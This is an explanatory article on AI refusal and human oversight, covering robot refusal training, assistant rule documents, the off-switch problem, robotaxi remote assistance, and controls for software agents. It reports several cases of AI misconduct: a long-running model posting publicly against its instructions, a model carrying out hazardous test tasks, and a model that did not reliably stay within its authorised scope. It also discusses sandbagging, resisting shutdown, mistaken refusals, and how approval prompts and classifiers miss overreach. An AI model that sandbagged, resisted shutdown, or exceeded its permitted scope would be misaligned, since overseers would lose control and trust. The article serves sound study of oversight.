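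A robot can also learn refusal from demonstrations. Ordinary recordings show completed tasks, and having people drive a robot close to danger is expensive and possibly unsafe. *HazardArena* (2026) describes a program that generates refusal demonstrations instead. In these, the robot begins a harmless part of the task, approaches the relevant area and then returns to a safe resting position. The training sets mix refusals with safely completed tasks, which should make the robot less likely to learn to always stop.

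### Rules for chat assistants

Companies that build chat assistants publish rules on refusal. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank OpenAI's own instructions above those from developers, who build products on the model, and developers' instructions above those from users. The assistant should refuse a request that conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 also ranks the people Claude answers to, but relies more on the model's own ethical judgement. Claude may decline as a conscientious objector, even when the request comes from Anthropic.

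Both documents let an assistant refuse some requests openly but forbid covert resistance. An assistant that declines should say so, though it need not always explain why. It may not deliberately do poor work while presenting it as its best, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's constitution also rules out expressing disagreement by lying, sabotage, or resisting shutdown or retraining, and the Model Spec forbids the assistant to pursue self-preservation or evade shutdown. Anthropic's constitution adds that refusal can itself become a means of pressure, so an assistant that objects should aim to avoid taking part rather than to steer what happens next.

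Both companies also consider unnecessary refusal a real drawback. The machines that Slavkovik and colleagues propose let a user overrule an ethical refusal simply by accepting liability, but these assistants do not. The documents describe intended behaviour, which training may not produce. Claude Fable 5.2 carried out some of the hazardous tasks in every setting of Alt's test.

### Refusing an act and resisting correction

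The main objection to letting an agent refuse is that a person whose instructions are sometimes ignored is not fully in control. Carey and Everitt's proof supports this objection for shutdown. If the agent disobeys a shutdown request even in rare circumstances, the person could in some situations be harmed because they cannot stop it. In the off-switch game, an overconfident agent is the most likely to resist, and Milli and colleagues show that an agent with an incomplete picture of people's preferences will refuse when it should not.

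An agent can refuse one instruction without resisting correction. A robot can decline to carry a parcel through a smoke-filled corridor and still stop at once whenever somebody tells it to. Carey and Everitt's obedience condition concerns only shutdown, so this robot can satisfy it. The way it refuses matters for their vigilance condition. If the robot explains that there is smoke, the teacher can use that information to decide whether to switch it off, but if it falsely says that the door was locked, the teacher may leave a faulty robot running.

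This reply has limits, because some corrections are instructions to act, such as "turn back" or "put that down", and a robot that may refuse any action may refuse those too. Doing nothing can also cause harm. In an example from Slavkovik and colleagues, a nurse robot ignores one patient's request for water because another patient is showing signs of cardiac arrest. If it had wrongly refused to help the second patient, its readiness to be switched off would not have helped that patient.

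When a robot refuses an instruction, the teacher can often still drive it with the joystick, so a mistaken refusal wastes only a few minutes. But *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) points out that robots in shared control and teleoperation can already override an operator's commands. If the delivery robot may also refuse joystick commands and it mistakenly detects smoke, the teacher can only switch it off, which leaves it in the corridor.

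## Remote drivers, remote advisers and supervised software agents

When a driverless car stops at a confusing road closure, the company that runs it can let an employee drive it remotely or only advise it. Almost every company running such vehicles in the United States says it has chosen advice. Developers of software agents, which browse the web, write code and use other programs, combine written instructions, requests for approval, takeovers by the user and technical limits to control them.

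### Driving from a distance and advising from a distance

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard usually called J3016 by engineers, sorts vehicles into six levels, from no automation (Level 0) to full automation (Level 5). Robotaxis are mostly at Level 4, meaning they drive themselves without anyone ready to take over, but only in certain areas or conditions. The standard calls the moment-to-moment work of driving, such as steering, braking and watching the road, the dynamic driving task.

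In remote driving, a person somewhere else performs all or part of the driving task in real time. FAME's *Remote driving* (2025), an entry in a European glossary that follows J3016, adds that the remote driver has the authority to overrule the automated system's steering and speed. J3016 does not count remote driving as automation, and it avoids the word "teleoperation" because people use it inconsistently. In remote assistance, a person somewhere else gives information or advice to a driverless vehicle. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) uses this definition in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

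A remote driver therefore controls execution, like the teacher with the joystick, while a remote assistant gives instructions. In work led by Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, an industry group published SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* in 2023 to clear up confusion between the two. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains that under the best practice the automated system "exclusively determines how to safely execute the suggestion". The industry's definition of assistance therefore allows the vehicle to decline a suggestion.

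### One assistance call

Suppose a Waymo robotaxi approaches a construction site where unusually placed cones could be closing either of two lanes. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) uses a similar example, and the company's later letter to the US Senate adds details.

1. The car's software finds the scene ambiguous and sends a question, such as which lane the cones are meant to close. It keeps control of the car and goes on trying to work out the answer.
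2. The request goes to a free agent with a certificate for that type of question.
3. The agent looks at live video from the car's outside cameras and at a 3D picture of what the car has detected. The agent can also rewind the video.
4. The agent answers the question, asks the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complicated cases, proposes a path.
5. The software compares the reply with what the sensors now detect, and follows it, delays it or rejects it.

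Waymo says the exchange takes seconds on average, and that its software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies. In one of the company's videos, an agent suggests a path around an obstacle, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter that path. When the road is clear, the car backs up, the agent suggests rejoining traffic, and the car does so.

Other companies give the person a different role in the decision. A Motional car stops and sends its own plan with its request. The human agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get past a blocked pick-up area. At May Mobility, agents can also approve choices that would take the vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. Such a movement requires the agent's approval, and the vehicle can still reject, adjust or delay it.

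### What the operators told the Senate

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey sent questions about remote staff to seven companies. All seven replied that the automated system does the driving, but they described different limits.

| Company | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | What else they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Give information or advice when a truck requests it |
| May Mobility | No | Suggest or approve driving choices |
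| Motional | No | Approve a plan or suggest a path |
| Nuro | No | Give limited, structured input |
| Tesla | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Give advice, change the path or destination, nudge the car a short way |
| Waymo | No, but see below | Answer questions, suggest a lane or path |
| Zoox | No | Assess the scene or suggest a path |

Tesla's letter describes direct control as the final step, after staff have tried every other intervention. The car must be stopped or moving at no more than 2 mph, and the software checks the connection quality and the car's state before it accepts commands. According to Tesla, direct control lets someone move a badly placed car at once instead of waiting for a colleague or a police officer to reach it.

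Waymo has a tool that comes close to this. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained human agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the way. Waymo does not call this remote driving, and says that nobody had used it outside training as of February 2026. But the agent chooses when the car moves and which of a few arcs it follows, so this is much closer to driving with a joystick than answering a question about cones is.

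People at the scene can also take over. After a shooting in Austin, a police officer climbed into the driver's seat of a Waymo and took nearly a minute, while talking to the company, to disengage the automated system and drive the car into a parking garage. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that the whole episode took less than three minutes, by Waymo's account. In Santa Monica, a Waymo travelling at 17 mph hit a student, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, leaving the driving to the car.

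### When the advice was wrong

On 12 January 2026 at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus in Austin stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars passed the bus on the bus's side of the road. The Waymo then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by, and a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB calls these findings preliminary and has not said why the agent gave that answer.

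*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the seven companies' replies, argues that this case casts doubt on their assurance that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox, for example, wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". The report also raises the possibility that the agent had no US driving licence or that a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture, but neither looks like the main explanation. The agent was in Michigan, whereas Waymo's agents without US licences are in the Philippines. The bus was still loading when the answer came, so a delay of a fraction of a second would have made no difference.

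The better explanation is probably that two kinds of advice call for different checks. If an agent proposes a path with a cyclist in it, the car's sensors detect the cyclist and the software can reject the path. But the car sent a question about the bus because its software was uncertain, so it had little evidence for rejecting the answer. The freedom to decline advice protects people when the vehicle has better information than the adviser, as a guide dog does, but much less when the vehicle has requested a fact it lacks.

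A calculation with invented numbers suggests what a designer could do about it. Suppose the software puts the probability that the bus is loading at 0.7 and treats agents as right 99 times out of 100. After a "No", Bayes' rule lowers the probability to about 0.02, so a car that acts on the likelier possibility drives on. But if passing a loading bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting a little longer, driving on has an expected harm of about 23, compared with 1 for waiting, so the car should wait and ask somebody else. If a second agent, judging independently, also says "No", the expected harm drops to about 0.24 and the car can go. Two agents who look at the same misleading picture would not be independent, so the second answer would reduce the expected harm by less.

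NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, began investigating Waymos passing school buses in October 2025, and Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles that December to update their software. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency opened a further inquiry because most of the incidents had happened after the fix. Updating the car's software would not by itself correct a mistaken agent.

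### Delay

Delay matters far more to a remote driver than to an adviser. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car travels 4.7 metres in that time at 35 mph, but only 1.3 metres at Tesla's limit of 10 mph. The shorter distance is presumably one reason for the limit.

The companies that gave figures mostly reported the time that information takes to travel one way.

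| Company | One-way delay |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Waymo, US agents | about 150 ms (median) |
| Waymo, agents abroad | about 250 ms (median) |
| Nuro | 200 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to agent, 80 ms back |
| Zoox | at worst 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | no figure given |

Markey's office treats the spread as a safety problem, since no federal standard sets a limit and every company has picked its own. Waymo replies that its cars never rely on remote staff to avoid a collision, which is a fair answer about crashes. A remote adviser also needs much longer to look and respond than any of the delays in the table. A car still moving at 35 mph would cover 78 metres during a five-second exchange, so the advice has to concern something that will still be true several seconds later, and the car has to check the road again before it acts.

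If the connection fails completely, several companies' vehicles pull over or stop by themselves. The senator's staff see this as an admission that the cars depend on people. It shows that the cars may need people to finish some trips, but not that they need people to stop safely. The staff are right, though, that the companies' argument assumes a car can always find a safe place to stop.

### How many people, and how often

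About 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of some 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Half work in the Philippines with Philippine driving licences, while a more senior team in the United States deals with collisions, the police and towing. That is about 43 cars per agent. If all the cars were on the road at once, each could take up at most 84 seconds of an agent's time per hour, or 2.3 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for each of the three simulated robots that Hoque and colleagues gave their supervisors.

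None of the seven companies would say how often its vehicles get help. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If each call took an agent 30 seconds, 70 agents could answer at most 8,400 calls an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles. The true rate must be lower because agents need slack between calls, but it is impossible to tell from staffing alone whether cars get help every ten miles or every thousand. Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen materially. Only Motional gives a breakdown over time. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent now, but that share could fall without the total number of interactions falling.

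The companies also did not publish how often a vehicle rejects advice, so the probability that a robotaxi complies is unknown outside the company that runs it. Yet the vehicle's right to reject advice is central to all the companies' safety arguments. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey has announced legislation that would set standards for the location and qualifications of remote staff and for the delay, and would require companies to report.

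Some of these calls also produce training data. Motional says its cars can learn from paths that a person has reviewed, so that they need less help later. An agent who proposes a path may thus influence many future trips without directly controlling the current one.

### When the car does not ask

Waymo's human agents respond to requests from the cars rather than watching them. This saves a great deal of attention but depends on the software detecting that something is wrong. If the software is confidently wrong, it sends no request, a limitation it shares with Chernova and Veloso's agent, which asked for demonstrations when it was unsure.

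In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes two of the incidents behind the decision. Three robotaxis entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101, and another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The restriction followed earlier incidents in April and May and a recall in June. It is unclear whether any of the cars requested help. If they did not, more or better advisers would not have prevented the incidents, but someone watching who could stop the car might have. Waymo said it would continue testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel who can override the car.

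### Software agents and the program around them

A software agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it. The model proposes an action, such as running a command, editing a file or clicking a button, and the program carries it out. Developers can therefore control the agent by training or instructing the model, or by writing the program to block certain actions. The model may not behave as it was trained or instructed to, but the program can block an action regardless of why the model proposed it.

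| Control | Who settles the action | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | The model | The model does something else |
| Approval that the model is supposed to request | The user, if the model asks | The model does not ask |
| Approval that the program enforces | The user, who can only accept or reject proposals | The user approves without reading |
| Takeover by the user | The user | The user notices the problem too late |
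| Technical limits | Whoever set the limits beforehand | The limit has a gap, or the harm lies inside it |

#### Written instructions

Coding agents read standing instructions from a text file in the user's project, called CLAUDE.md for Anthropic's Claude Code and AGENTS.md for OpenAI's Codex. A user might write "never publish anything without asking me". The text becomes part of the model's input, so it can make an action more or less likely but can't rule it out. Anthropic's documentation describes the file as context, not enforced configuration.

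Long tasks make this weakness more serious. If a model had a one in 1,000 chance of breaking an instruction at each step where it applied, it would break it at least once in about 2 per cent of tasks with 20 such steps and in about 63 per cent of tasks with 1,000. In July 2026 OpenAI described a long-running model that had posted publicly against its instructions. A model with working access to a public site can disregard an instruction not to post. It could not have posted on its own if it had been unable to reach the site, or if the program had held the post until a person approved it.

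#### Approval before an action

OpenAI released Operator, an agent that works in a web browser, in January 2025 and folded it into ChatGPT agent that summer. The company trained the model to request confirmation before important steps such as placing an order or sending an email. In an earlier test, a version without such safeguards made troublesome mistakes in 13 of 100 typical tasks. Five of these were potentially severe or hard to undo, such as an email to the wrong person. On a later test of 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, the model requested confirmation 92 per cent of the time on average. The safeguard depended on the model following the instruction to ask first, so the user had no chance to object in the remaining cases.

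Coding agents mostly enforce approval in the program itself. In its default mode, Claude Code reads files freely but needs the user's approval for edits and most commands. The user can block any of these actions but does not choose among alternatives, much like a May Mobility agent who receives a proposal from the vehicle.

This works only as long as people read what they approve. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accept 93 per cent of permission requests. The rate may be this high because nearly all the requests are fine or because people have stopped reading them, and it is impossible to tell which from the figure alone. People could easily get into the habit of not reading. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and a user reads each for five seconds, the user spends almost an hour and a half reading for every harmful one.

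As people gain experience with a software agent, they seem to stop approving each action and instead watch for trouble and interrupt. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to more than 40 per cent after about 750 sessions. Interruptions also rise with experience, from about 5 per cent of the model's turns to about 9 per cent. This resembles the change from labelling every state in DAgger to taking over in HG-DAgger. Part of the change may come from who keeps using the tool, because the averages compare different people as well as different amounts of experience.

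Anthropic also found that, on the most complicated tasks, the model stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. These questions are useful if the model asks them at the right moments, but the count does not measure that.

#### Taking over the browser

An interruption stops the agent, while a takeover also lets the user perform the action. OpenAI's Operator handed its browser to the user when a website required a password or payment details. The agent did nothing while the user typed, and OpenAI said it did not collect or screenshot what the user entered. Like a remote driver, the user controlled execution, but had no control over learning because nothing was recorded.

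On sensitive sites such as email, Operator also had a watch mode, which paused the agent when the user went inactive or left the page. The program could check that the page was open but not that the user was paying attention. Takeover can also come too late, since an agent sends an email in one step, before the user can read it and intervene. Approval beforehand suits single irreversible actions better, while takeover suits long tasks that go wrong gradually. Figures on how often people take over a browser agent are much harder to find than figures on approval.

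#### Technical limits

A sandbox is a restricted environment in which the operating system blocks certain operations. A coding agent's sandbox might let it write only to the project folder and connect only to a list of approved websites. If the model proposes a command to delete a file elsewhere, the command fails, whether the model misread the task, broke an instruction or obeyed malicious text it found on a web page. Codex therefore has separate settings for what the agent can technically do and for when it has to ask for approval.

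Sandboxes can also reduce the number of requests a user has to approve, because the program does not need to ask about actions that cannot reach anything important. In October 2025 Anthropic reported that sandboxing had cut permission requests by 84 per cent in its own use. At that rate, a user who would otherwise see 50 requests a day would see eight, few enough that they might read each one.

The person who sets the limits has to foresee what matters, as with instructions written beforehand. If the agent may send email from the user's account, the sandbox cannot distinguish a good email from a bad one. For such cases, the automatic mode that Anthropic introduced in March 2026 uses a second model, a classifier, to check proposed actions and block those that seem to go beyond what the user asked for. In a small test on real examples of overreach, it missed 17 per cent. Like the Blocker of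 Saunders and colleagues, it is weak in situations unlike its training examples.

A model's behaviour therefore still matters inside a sandbox, since every useful agent has some access that it could misuse. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI could have released the model with narrower access, but that would have removed much of the reason to use it. Withholding a model is the only control that depends on neither the model's compliance nor the user's attention.

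### What European law asks of the overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act deals with human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes systems for hiring, credit scoring and many kinds of police work. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system has to enable the overseer to do five things:

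- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The last two items, which concern control of execution, let a person block or undo the system's output and stop the system, but they do not require it to carry out every positive instruction. They are compatible with an agent that may decline to act but always stops when told to. Carey and Everitt draw a similar distinction between obeying an instruction and obeying a shutdown request. An overseer who could only answer the system's questions would probably not be enough, because that person could not intervene unless the system asked.

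The item on relying too much on the output is relevant to approval requests, because a dialogue box that people accept 93 per cent of the time lets them refuse but does little to keep them alert. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, it generally forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This makes the second opinion, the remedy in the school-bus calculation, a legal requirement.

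Cars fall under the EU's vehicle approval rules, not directly under Article 14, but the Act requires the European Commission to take the oversight requirements into account when it adds to those rules. A coding or browsing agent may fall under Article 14 if somebody uses it for a high-risk purpose, such as sorting job applications, but not merely because it acts by itself.

For systems that are high-risk because of their use, these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, the amendment moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.
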